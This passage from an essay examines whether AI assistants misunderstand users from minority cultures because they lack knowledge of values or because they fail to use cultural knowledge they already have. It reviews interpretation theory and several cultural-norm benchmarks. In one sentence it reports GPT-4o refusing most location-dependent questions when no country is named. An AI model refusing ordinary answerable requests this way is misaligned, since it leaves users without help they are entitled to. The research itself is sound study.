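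Davidson applies the same reasoning to desires. A person's desires are tied to the things in the world that cause them, so an interpreter must start by assuming that those things attract and repel the person much as they do the interpreter. He writes that "finding the common ground is not subsequent to understanding, but a condition of it." People can still disagree about values, but their disagreements make sense only against a background of agreement.

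If Davidson is right, a system with no expectations about what people value could not understand anyone's requests. This is a philosophical argument for something like premise 3, but the agreement on values it requires may be quite thin. In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer accepts Davidson's account of interpretation for the sake of argument and asks which values it requires people to share. Lillehammer's answer is a limited range of basic, mostly formal values, such as being consistent and pursuing one's desires in line with one's beliefs. Communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, but their agreement on that word settles very little. The principle of charity also doesn't determine whether somebody should prefer ice cream to pickled eels. Davidson allowed that ideas of fairness and justice play no special part in working out what people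 think and want.

Lillehammer is arguing against Davidson's claim that values are objective, but the objection matters here too. In the dinner example, charity supports assuming that the user has some purpose in sending the message, and perhaps that they want to keep a colleague's goodwill. But it gives no reason to set the prior for an indirect refusal at 0.7 instead of 0.1.

Davidson's argument also fits badly with the cultural part of premise 3. His interpreter begins with no knowledge of the speaker's language or attitudes, and comes to understand the speaker by assuming broad similarity and then correcting that assumption. On this account, a prior about people in general is enough when combined with a great deal of observation. An assistant needs cultural expectations because it often has only one message to go on and much less chance to correct itself.

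Philosophers also disagree about what charity should assume about beliefs. Siantonas (2023), in a doctoral thesis that traces the principle through several philosophers, concludes that interpreters should assume people believe well, given their situation, instead of assuming most of their beliefs are true. These assumptions differ when a person has been misled or lacks information. Someone who asks for directions to an office that moved yesterday has a false belief but may still be reasonable. To read that request correctly, an assistant has to know what the user had reason to think, which is knowledge of the user's circumstances more than of their values.

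### When people see a situation differently

Mistakes about what a person knows can easily lead to mistakes about what they want. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes this person understands bike lanes might conclude that they are trying to get hit by a bicycle. In another example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only by walking through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked infers that she prefers fast food.

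Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption, because it takes the person to be planning with an accurate picture of the world. Rane and colleagues instead apply Bayes' rule to the person's goal and their concepts together:

P(goal, concepts | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal, concepts) × P(goal, concepts)

Rane and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated walkers in three small mazes. Some blocks in each maze had gaps that a walker could pass through. One walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but treated every block as solid, so it could reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard method wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method inferred the preference correctly. When a walker understood the gaps, the two methods performed about equally well. The researchers then showed the same routes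 to 100 people, whose judgments were much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's.

This experiment supports the broader version of premise 3, since the observer needed expectations about how the walker saw the maze as well as about what the walker wanted. But the joint method only had to include one extra possibility, that the walker had not noticed the gaps. It could then infer the preference correctly without any other information about the walker's values.

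The maze also reverses the roles in the taarof case, because the maze's observer understood something the walker did not, while an assistant that takes the taxi driver literally misses something the driver understands. The joint method already had both ways of seeing the maze among its options, so its success does not show that a system could discover a concept it had never considered. Such a system has the same problem as one that gives the concept a prior of zero.

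### Predicting some wants from others

A prior would be much easier to build if a system could infer many of a person's wants from a few. De Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes this kind of inference in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. People care about far more things than their actions ever reveal, so an AI has to predict most of what they value from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx gives the example that we can be confident a cousin of the French president Emmanuel Macron does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, although we have never observed the cousin around scorpions. We infer this from the cousin's likely concern for health and from what scorpions do to people.

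Many wants have this structure, in which a person values one thing because it leads to another. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine will help, an observer can predict that she wants the vaccine. The proposed formula adds up an outcome's value in itself and its effects on other things the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of outcome o. Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much o changes the expected value connected with another outcome xᵢ, according to the person's own beliefs about cause and effect.

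The dinner example shows how this could work, again with made-up numbers. Suppose the user values keeping the colleague's goodwill at 10 and losing it at 0. In a community where people easily take offence at a plain refusal, the user may believe that a plain refusal has a 60% chance of keeping that goodwill and an indirect one has a 90% chance. The indirect refusal is then worth 10 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 3 more. Where people regard a plain answer as ordinary courtesy, both chances might be 90%, and the difference would be zero. The two users care equally about their colleagues but want different messages. An assistant could predict what each user wants from one widely shared value and one local fact about how people take refusals.

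This proposal is theoretical, and de Font-Reaulx does not test it on a model. It works best for wants that serve a more basic purpose, so a system could not use it to infer whether somebody likes pickled eels. The system also needs to know the person's more basic values and beliefs. The scorpion is an easy case because nearly everyone wants to stay healthy. Politeness is harder because people may value indirectness partly for its own sake, as a way of showing respect.

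However, the proposal gives reason to doubt group averages as a source of priors. Many wants depend on a person's particular circumstances, and some concern events that have never happened before. Knowing that high earners tend to prefer opera to country music is little help in working out what one of them wants to write to a colleague. De Font-Reaulx accepts that statistics work well in some areas, such as predicting which songs a listener will enjoy.

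### How much a prior has to contain

A system that infers intentions needs some prior, but premise 5 requires broad value knowledge, which is much more. In the dinner example, the prior is a single number, the share of people in the user's position who want an indirect refusal. An assistant could get that number right without knowing what the same people think of debt, marriage or burial.

A defender of the argument can reply that a general-purpose assistant will receive every kind of request. Even for this request, the prior of 0.7 might change if the colleague is also the user's boss, if the dinner is a wedding, or if the user has already refused twice. Ten yes-or-no details like these would produce 1,024 versions of the request, and nobody could write down the right prior for each. To set those priors, the assistant would have to understand why people in the community care about how others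 refuse them, and similar understanding would help with many other requests.

This is a good argument that a useful prior can't be just a list, but it is less convincing as a case for broad value knowledge. If many wants follow from a few common aims and some facts about how people react, a fairly compact body of knowledge could cover most of the 1,024 cases. Broad value knowledge also covers many communities, whereas serving a shopkeeper in Nepal requires expectations about what that shopkeeper, and perhaps their customers and relatives, would ask for. A company serving the whole world needs to cover many more communities, but its assistant doesn't need all of that knowledge to understand any one user.

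The prior also does not have to describe a culture. Some of the most useful expectations are about people in general, such as that taxi drivers want to be paid, and others are about one individual. In De Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies can guess that he mistook it for tuna, without knowing where he comes from. If someone has asked an assistant to write ten refusals and kept the indirect version eight times, those choices are a better guide to the eleventh than the person's nationality.

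Expectations about a community matter most when the assistant knows little about the individual, such as when a new user sends a first message. However, the disagreements among Indian regions over everyday customs suggest that a prior for a whole country may be wrong for one part of it. In the dinner example, even an accurate prior for the user's own community is wrong about a third of the time. But without a community prior, the assistant falls back on its default prior, which is likely to fit minority-culture users worse than it fits other users.

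## Whether the missing knowledge is knowledge of values

Suppose an Egyptian user asks an assistant to write a short guide to dinner at her grandmother's house for a friend from abroad. The assistant might lack three kinds of knowledge:

- A fact: molokhia, one of the dishes, is a stew of green leaves.
- A norm: a guest should leave a little food on the plate, to show that there was plenty.
- A value: people care about appreciating the effort a host has put into a meal.

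The argument from worse service works only if much of the missing knowledge is knowledge of values. A norm is much closer to a fact than to a value, since it can be stated in a single sentence.

Someone can also know the value without knowing the norm. The norm and value above come from a test item about a guest called Michael, who finishes all his food to show that he enjoyed the meal. He wants to show appreciation, as an Egyptian guest would, but he does it the wrong way. Simply Psychology's *Norms and Values In Sociology* makes a similar point about honesty, which on its own doesn't settle whether a friend must share an unflattering opinion of a haircut.

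### Phrasing and propriety

In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas distinguished two ways people from different cultures misunderstand what a speaker means. In a pragmalinguistic failure, someone gives an expression a different force than native speakers do. In a sociopragmatic failure, people judge aspects of the social situation differently, such as how large a favour is or how close two people are.

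In the Iranian taxi, a passenger who takes "Be my guest" as a real offer makes a pragmalinguistic error. A passenger who recognizes the polite formula but thinks one protest is enough before accepting makes a sociopragmatic error. The Korean hint about an empty parking spot and the British meaning of "pants" are matters of phrasing, which a good phrasebook could cover.

Under Thomas's distinction, then, some of the clearest misreadings are not evidence of missing knowledge of values. The sociopragmatic failures may still be, but they can also come from not knowing a norm, such as how many times to insist on paying.

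### Supplying norms and values separately

One way to find out what a model lacks is to give it different kinds of information and see which helps. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of test, using 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The stories were based on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and models had to judge whether a character's behaviour was acceptable. The three best models scored 51 to 56% when given only the country, and 59 to 63% when also given a general value, such as "hygiene in dining". When given a specific rule, such as not eating with the left hand, the two best scored 82% and 88%, although GPT-4, which scored 88%, had also written the stories.

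People from India, China and South Korea who were given the country and the value judged 91.6% of a small sample of stories correctly. They presumably knew their own countries' norms already, so this doesn't show that they worked out the norms from the values.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger and more informative test. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from the same 75 countries, each built around one norm from the Cultural Atlas. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to advise the host what to do with it. The norm is to open it later. For 3,495 scenarios, the benchmark also includes a value behind the norm, taken from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19.

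Arif and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B, under eight conditions. The models either chose between two options or wrote advice in their own words. Two other language models judged whether the written advice matched the norm, and agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time. The table gives the percentage of written answers that matched.

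| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Value* | 64.3 | 60.8 | 75.1 |
| Norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and value* | 75.9 | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| Country and norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country, value and norm* | 93.2 | 91.8 | 98.1 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

*Only the 3,495 scenarios with a value.

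On those 3,495 scenarios, the models scored 62.9%, 69.4% and 77.4% when given only the country, so a value alone helped about as much as the country alone. Giving them both the country and a value raised the scores by 8.4 to 13.0 points over the country alone. When given the country and the norm, every model scored above 92%, and adding a value made little difference.

The models' answers suggest why adding a value to the prompt helps. When Arif and colleagues asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks. According to the Cultural Atlas, Hungarians are expected to spend much of their free time with family, and Gemma put visiting family first once the prompt included the relevant value. Given only the country, Llama recommended that a company in Sudan choose a representative with language skills and expertise. When the prompt added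 that authority and status matter, it recommended a senior, respected figure. Arif and colleagues conclude that the value helps the model choose among behaviours it already associates with the country, rather than supplying the behaviour itself.

The multiple-choice scores fit this explanation. Given only a value, the models picked the right option 81.6% to 94.1% of the time, much more often than they produced the right advice themselves.

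Even the gain of 8.4 to 13.0 points probably overstates what value knowledge contributes. A language model wrote each value statement after seeing the norm, and some statements repeated the norm's words. When the statement and norm shared no content words, the gain was 6.6 to 11.1 points. But someone who knew the answer had still picked the relevant value from a list of 19. In an ordinary conversation, the assistant would have to work out that the relevant value for a free weekend in Hungary is family rather than, say, pleasure.

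### The English-speaking default

When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States more often than those of the other 70 countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 points. Arif and colleagues read 45 of the answers that went against other countries' norms. Nearly all of these recommended a specific behaviour, typically direct, punctual and informal. The models therefore seem to default to a particular set of customs, close to those of an American office.

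Naming the country cut the lead to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. Much of the disadvantage thus came from failing to identify where the scene took place, since the models had already learned many of the norms and applied them once given the country. Supplying a value without the country left the lead at 20.0 to 21.8 points. This counts against the view that the missing knowledge is knowledge of values, because information about what people cared about barely reduced the disadvantage of the other 70 countries.

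Naming the country also affected whether the models accepted a true norm. When a norm from outside the English-speaking countries differed from a model's default answer, the model followed it only 61 to 67% of the time if the prompt didn't name the country, and 88 to 92% of the time if it did. When a prompt stated that people point with their chins, Gemma's answer called this a trick question, but Gemma accepted the same custom once the prompt set the scene in Samoa. A model may therefore reject a custom that a user describes without saying where it comes from.

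### What happens when the norm is false

A model given the true norm may score well just by repeating the prompt, without understanding the custom. To test this, Arif and colleagues paired each country with a norm that said the opposite of the real one. The models then agreed with the real norm less often than when they had no information at all. Given only the country, for example, Llama correctly answered that people in Sweden may politely decline a second helping, but after reading the reversed norm, it called declining impolite.

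The models still had the correct information. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and at each layer it can draw on the words that came before. Arif and colleagues blocked Llama and Gemma from drawing on the words of the false norm while they answered. In a sample of 400 scenarios, this raised accuracy from 18.0% to 58.0% for Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% for Gemma, almost exactly their accuracy when the prompt contained no norm. Blocking the norm in only a few middle layers produced most of the effect.

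The improvement came mainly from scenarios that the models could already answer from the country alone. On these, blocking the false norm raised Llama's score from 25.5% to 88.9% and Gemma's from 17.6% to 85.7%. On the others, Llama's score reached only 13.9% and Gemma's 25.8%. Qwen's design didn't allow the same intervention, but overwriting its internal record of the false norm early in processing had a similar effect.

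How the prompt presented the norm mattered more than whether it was true. When the prompt credited the false norm to a guide to local customs, the models gave the correct answer 5.0 to 7.5% of the time. When the user added that it might not be right, the rate rose to 43.2% for Llama, 59.5% for Gemma and 91.0% for Qwen.

These failures come from the model's readiness to accept whatever the prompt states, not from ignorance of values or even norms. Some of its success with true norms comes from the same readiness, which makes that success less impressive. A short statement of the custom can repair an answer, but only if the statement comes from a reliable source.

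### Training that carries over to new countries

Arif and colleagues then trained the models on scenarios from 67 countries and tested them on eight others, including Egypt, Ethiopia and Indonesia. In the first version, the training prompts named only the country, and the models learned from answers that followed that country's norms. Scores on the eight test countries rose by 6.8 points for Llama, 8.0 for Gemma and 3.6 for Qwen.

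This could mean that the models had learned something general about how norms work and applied it to new countries. But Llama's score rose even more, from 43.1% to 64.6%, when the test prompts named no country, so it can't have been working out a particular country's norms in that case. More likely, it had learned to recommend customs common in many of the training countries, or to commit to a custom instead of listing options.

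The first version also made the models follow false norms more often. After training on a second version, which included examples that corrected false norms, the models answered correctly 85 to 93% of the time when the prompt contained a false norm, in both seen and unseen countries. When the norm was true, accuracy fell by about 5 to 7 points. The models had learned a general skill, how to treat claims about customs, which doesn't require knowing each country's customs. With only the country in the prompt, no model exceeded 79% after either kind of training, so gaps in their knowledge of norms probably remained.

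### Norms that nobody has listed

Most of these results suggest that the models lack ordinary knowledge rather than knowledge of values. When a model doesn't know a norm, stating the norm in one sentence usually fixes the answer, while stating a general value helps much less.

However, the experiment supplied a norm for each scenario, and an assistant in use would not have one for every request. CultureLens has about 120 norms per country on average, and even the request to decline a dinner can come in far more versions. If a model could derive unwritten norms from values, it would still need to know those values, even though they add little once the norm is in the prompt.

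The best evidence that values can do this comes from surveys of people. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in each of ten situations. Much of the variation followed a single dimension, how much a society prioritises concerns such as care and liberty over those such as purity. Societies that gave more weight to care and liberty were more permissive in general, especially about behaviour that people considered vulgar, but stricter about behaviour that could harm others in a particular situation.

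*Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) presents a related theory that predicts norms from how much moral concern a behaviour raises, what type of concern it is, and how sensitive a society is to that type. The theory accounted for 76% of the variance in norms for 19 morally contentious behaviours. An assistant could make a reasonable guess about a behaviour that no guidebook covers if it knew only what kind of objection the behaviour raises and how much the society minds that kind of thing.

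But this method predicts how acceptable a behaviour is, and many norms are more specific than that. An assistant can't infer from a society's concern for purity how many flowers to bring or what colour the wrapping should be. Rao and colleagues found that models did worst on gifts, where the norms often concern such details.

Models also seem to know little about how societies differ in everyday norms. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the ratings from the 90-society survey. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. The correlation between their estimates and the survey across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most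 of the survey's respondents were students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

The models did much better on norms about kissing and flirting than on norms about talking or reading a newspaper. We would expect roughly this pattern if they were guessing from a general impression of how traditional each society is, because that impression helps with kissing but is almost useless for newspapers. People may also write more explicitly about vulgar behaviour, as the researchers suggest. We can't tell from the low scores whether the models lacked information or failed to use it.

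*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that training models only on answers to a values survey could make them represent different cultures' norms as more alike, while adding descriptions and stories about each culture made those representations more distinct. This suggests that values alone are a poor source of specific norms, at least when training supplies them as survey answers.

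In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026), small models learned norms from experience. Each model talked with a simulated person from one of five countries, who would grant a request only if the model followed an unstated norm. In one version, the model received a score for its behaviour after each conversation and wrote down the norms it had inferred, such as presenting business cards with both hands. These notes also helped in new scenarios. A model may therefore be able to learn some norms without being given a list of values.

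Liu and colleagues also tried a memory that recorded the other person's beliefs and desires, which is closer to recording values. The written norms sustained learning better, but they came with a score at the end of each conversation, while the other memory was updated after every remark without a score, so the comparison doesn't show that recording norms works better than recording values. The countries, which included Japan and France, are also well documented, so the models may have been recalling norms rather than discovering them.

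None of these experiments directly tests whether knowing a community's values lets a model work out norms it has never encountered. The nearest result in CultureLens came from adding a value to the prompt, which corrected 41 to 54% of the answers that had gone against the norm when the prompt gave only the country. But the models may have already known some of those norms, and the writer of the value statements had seen the answers. A better test would use an invented community, or one absent from the training data. Researchers could give one model the community's values and another a sample of its norms, then test both on the community's other norms.

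### When the user wants to depart from custom

Like the taarof test, all of these benchmarks measure agreement with custom, and an individual may want something else. The Hungarian with a free weekend might prefer the thermal baths. CultureLens counted Gemma's suggestion as a shortfall because it left out the family, although nobody in the scenario had said what they wanted. Arif and colleagues also read 60 answers that the judges had rated as only partly matching the norm. In 14, the model mentioned the custom as one option and left the choice to the person. That might be the better answer from an assistant that is trying to find out what its user wants.

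Rao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. The Cultural Atlas records each country's dominant customs, and the researchers recommend that models adapt to preferences users provide instead of imposing norms on them. *CURE* also criticizes tests that mainly check whether an answer matches one predefined norm, because they don't measure whether the model can explain the norm or adapt it to the setting.

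Arif and colleagues tested how models respond when someone does want to depart from custom. They rewrote the false norms as genuine requests from a person in the scenario, such as a host who asks a guest to keep their shoes on. Before extra training, Llama did what the person asked in 74.9% of its answers, Gemma in 83.7% and Qwen in 84.1%. Training made the models better at correcting false norms, but it lowered these figures to 25.6%, 36.0% and 21.0%.

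When the researchers added examples of such requests to Llama's training, it followed every request in the test and nearly always mentioned that the usual custom differed. It still gave the correct answer about 82% of the time when the prompt paired a country with a false norm. The requests were all genuine and similar in form, so it isn't clear whether Llama could tell a real request from a false claim in the same wording. But Llama only had to learn that a person's own request takes priority over the custom, which required no further knowledge of anyone's values.

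## When a model knows the culture but does not use what it knows

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. If someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange", but if the question mentions pumpkins in Japan, it answers "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, use this example to introduce the explicit–implicit localization gap, the difference between how well a model handles a culture when the prompt names the country and when only the prompt's language indicates the country.

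GPT-4o has the relevant fact but doesn't use it when it answers "orange." Such failures are a problem for premise 3, which attributes misreadings to missing cultural and value priors. If a model can have detailed knowledge of a culture and still answer badly, a bad answer is weak evidence that those priors are missing.

Researchers can test whether a model lacks knowledge of a culture or has it but doesn't use it by adding a hint about who the user is, or an instruction to consider who the user is, without adding any information about the culture. If the answer improves, the model probably already had the information.

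### When only the language gives a hint

Veselovsky and colleagues gave seven models questions with two possible answers, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". One version of each question was in English and began with a statement like "I live in Russia." The other was in the local language and didn't name a country. The languages were Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with English for comparison.

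The models usually chose the local answer at least 10 percentage points more often when the prompt named the country. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali. Bigger models had smaller gaps. For example, Llama 3.1's gap was 37 points at 8 billion parameters and 20 points at 70 billion.

Weak language skill explains some of this, since the version that named the country was in English, but it can't explain most of it. When the researchers put a single local word in front of the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, the gap shrank sharply for every model and language, even though an extra word doesn't make a Bengali question easier to read.

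They also tried changing the internal state of one model, Gemma 2 9B, while it answered. At each layer, a model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these numbers over prompts that named a country, subtracted the average over similar prompts that didn't, and added the difference, v, to the model's state:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the change. The table gives the percentage of answers that fitted the local culture, including results for a vector averaged only from the other countries.

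| Country | No country named | Vector from other countries | Vector from this country | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |
| United States | 59.9 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 89.5 |

Steering narrowed the gap but never closed it. The vector from other countries is the most informative because it raised the Russian score by 14 points, even though it is unlikely to have carried facts about Russia. The researchers saw a similar improvement when every option came from a different culture, which suggests that the vector did more than push the model away from the one American answer that most of the questions offered.

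This is good evidence that models can have cultural knowledge they don't use, but it doesn't explain why minority-culture users get worse service. Without a named country, Gemma did no better for the United States than for Bangladesh. It is hard for anyone to say which name is common "here" without knowing where "here" is. When the prompt gave no country, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names.

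### When the model can name the user's country

Miao and colleagues separated two steps that the pumpkin example combines: working out where the user is from and answering accordingly. Their dataset, CAPRI, has 4,992 English conversations with users from ten countries, including Brazil, India, Iran and South Korea. In one conversation, the user gives the name Antoine and a phone number in the French format, then asks what temperature a thermometer in a picture shows. The thermometer has both Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, and a helpful assistant would answer in Celsius.

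Most of the conversations, 3,672 of them, ask for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. Miao and colleagues chose units because countries standardize them, so there is a clear right answer, which is often not true of norms. They describe the ideal answer with a formula:

P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

X is the conversation, B is a possible background for the user, y is an answer, and the sum is over all backgrounds. The model should work out how likely each background is, decide how it would answer a user with that background, and then average over the backgrounds, weighting each by its likelihood.

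Suppose a model infers from a user's postcode that the user is 80% likely to be French and 20% likely to be American. If it always quotes euros to users it knows are French and dollars to users it knows are American, it should quote euros to this user with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. A model that identifies the user as French and quotes dollars anyway has the right P(B | X) but doesn't use it.

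The tested models often failed to use what they knew about a user's culture. Without hints, they could almost never name the user's country, and they chose the right units 30 to 60% of the time. With one hint in the conversation, they could name the country about 80% of the time, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. After two hints, they named the country almost perfectly but still lagged on units, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's cultural background.

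The models generally knew the units too. When users stated their country, as in "I am from France", the gap narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2, which seemed unable to connect countries with units. People who had lived in the relevant countries picked the right units 91.2% of the time when they played the assistant. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had removed annotators who gave mostly wrong answers, but it shows that the hints were clear enough for people to choose the right units.

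Models chose units better when they reasoned before answering, and better still when the prompt told them to infer the user's background first. With that instruction, the best models chose the right units about as often as they named the right country, or more often. Smaller versions of Qwen and Gemma improved less and still chose the right units clearly less often than they named the right country.

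The instruction contained no information about France or Celsius, so the best models must already have had the knowledge they needed. This is the clearest case in any of these studies of models failing to use what they know, and also the easiest to fix.

### When the knowledge concerns norms

Norms might be harder to use than a simple fact such as a unit. *CultureForest* (2026) tests this with 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions. Each question depends on three norms from the Cultural Atlas. In one scenario, a young man at a family gathering in Kabul wants to greet his female cousin. He should not offer his left hand, touch her beyond a handshake, or wink. In the correct option, he places his right hand on his chest and greets her from a comfortable distance.

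When choosing from a list of four options, the leading models were right more than 90% of the time. When models had to judge each option separately and get all four right, the best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 53.3%. This drop looks worse than it is, because a model that judged each option correctly 85% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 52% of the time.

To separate having norms from using them, the researchers checked whether each model called a norm true and its negation false. They then split the chance of success by K, the share of a question's three norms that the model has:

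P(correct) = Σ P(correct | K = k) × P(K = k)

P(K = k) represents what the model knows, and P(correct | K = k) represents how well it does with that much knowledge. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model knows most of the norms for 70% of questions, and answers 60% of those and 40% of the rest correctly. It scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. Teaching it all the missing norms would raise its score only to 60%, because it would still misuse them in 40% of cases.

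The real models followed this pattern. They did better on questions where they knew most of the norms, but GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy and the lowest coverage of norms among the leading models. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 was less than half a point, so their ranking means little. The coverage test may also have underestimated GPT-5.2, since a cautious model might refuse to call a sweeping statement about a culture simply true. Still, differences in coverage clearly didn't determine which models did best.

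Putting the three norms in the prompt is a more direct test, because then every model has the knowledge. All the models improved, but the improvement levelled off among larger models. Letting models reason at length helped only modestly, and it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average score from 52.8% to 49.3%.

Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family did better overall, but *CultureForest* reports that differences between regions didn't shrink. When models had to judge all four options, the gap between the best and worst regions was 17 points for the smallest model and 51 for a much larger one, but this comparison is misleading because the smallest model averaged only 7%, which left little room for a gap. When the models wrote their own answers, scored from −100 to 100, the regional gap fell from 101 to 78 points. Some of every gap is also due to chance, since each region has only about 100 questions.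 Scale may reduce the gap, but it doesn't seem to eliminate it.

In their written answers, models broke a norm less than 1% of the time on average. More often they didn't address it at all; GPT-5.2, for example, left out about 30% of norms. A user would find such advice vague rather than offensive.

### When the request does not mention the norm

In the Kabul scenario, the question and the norms are both about greetings, but real requests often don't point to the norm that matters. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case with health questions from 60 fictional users in six cultures, including Afghan, Māori and Nepali. Each user held only some of their culture's values, and those values determined which norms they followed. For example, an Afghan user who respected authority and valued politeness might hesitate to ask questions.

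Each user's 18 earlier conversations with an assistant revealed these norms without naming the culture. Five models then answered 52 real questions from health forums, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the answers accommodated the user's norms. For norms that the user followed, the table gives the percentage that the models accommodated. It omits Qwen 3.5, which failed to finish half of its answers when given extra context.

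| Model | No context | Past conversations | Conversations and step-by-step prompt | Norms stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 4.9 | 10.5 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 90B | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 14.5 |

The models did much better with users who rejected their culture's norms. GPT-5.2's advice suited those users 51.7% of the time after it read their conversations and 47.3% of the time without any context, so it had mostly given its usual advice, which happened to fit them.

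The last column matters most for the argument because those prompts stated the user's norms outright, and the models still mostly ignored them. Those failures were not caused by a lack of knowledge or by difficulty working out who the user was.

The scores are probably too low. A short answer about a rash can't reasonably accommodate every norm a person holds, and GPT-5.2's judgments matched those of each human annotator only 62 to 64% of the time. Even so, models did much better on the etiquette scenarios of Arif and colleagues, where they followed a stated norm more than 90% of the time when they were also given the country. This is probably because those scenarios asked directly about the behaviour the norm governs, while in the health questions the model had to identify that a norm about family decisions, for example, was relevant to a question about treatment.

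In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) found another case in which models seem to know more than they use. They asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States whether men or women usually do each of 22 jobs and household tasks. Eight models answered the same question directly and also wrote film scenes, podcasts and other media about someone doing each job or task.

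The models' direct answers followed local opinion well, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. In the media they wrote, characters were much more often male, a shift of 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Outside the United States, the shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba but much smaller in English.

This isn't clearly a mistake about what the user wants. Nobody asked for a typical engineer or cook, and about 75% of characters in human-made film and television are male too. The models may have drawn on their knowledge of films instead of their knowledge of Kenya. If the user wanted a story that fits local life, the models still failed to use the relevant knowledge.

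### What models assume when nobody tells them

A model that does not use its cultural knowledge can fall back on its default prior. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) measured this default with 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. They asked 32 models these questions in 12 languages without naming a country. The dataset has 2,156 answers for 49 places.

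Their measure for the languages other than English is the share of responses that contain the American answer, minus the share expected from coincidence:

B = P(observed) − P(expected)

The second term is needed because the dataset lists 21 as the drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States. On average, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%.

Much of this excess is harmless. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one unnecessarily. In 6.5%, the model gave the American answer instead of the local one. For example, when asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date of the American constitution. In another 8.7%, the language is spoken in several countries and the model favoured an answer that matched the American one. For example, a model asked in Spanish for the emergency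 number gave 911, which works in Mexico but not in Spain.

Within a language, the models also favoured countries with more speakers. They gave answers for Honduras and Bolivia less often than expected in Spanish, and the same was true for Haiti and Mali in French. People from these countries get a worse default than people from Spain or France, which fits the pattern of worse service for minority-culture users.

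Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause of the American default. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, strengthened the default in every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared, presumably without erasing what the models had learned about Indonesian law. It also taught the models to list more possible answers, often including the American one. Larger models, which tend to have more knowledge, also had a stronger American default.

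Arif and colleagues found a similar default inside their models, where naming the United States changed the internal state less than naming any other country. But the default only partly matches an American user. In CAPRI conversations without any hints, when models guessed a country, they most often guessed the United States, and they nearly always gave prices in dollars. Yet they mostly gave measurements in metric units, which Americans rarely use.

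Miao and colleagues searched a large collection of web text and found about twice as many mentions of "USD" as of all the other currencies in their study combined. This suggests that models sometimes give the most familiar answer regardless of who is asking.

### What unused knowledge does to the argument

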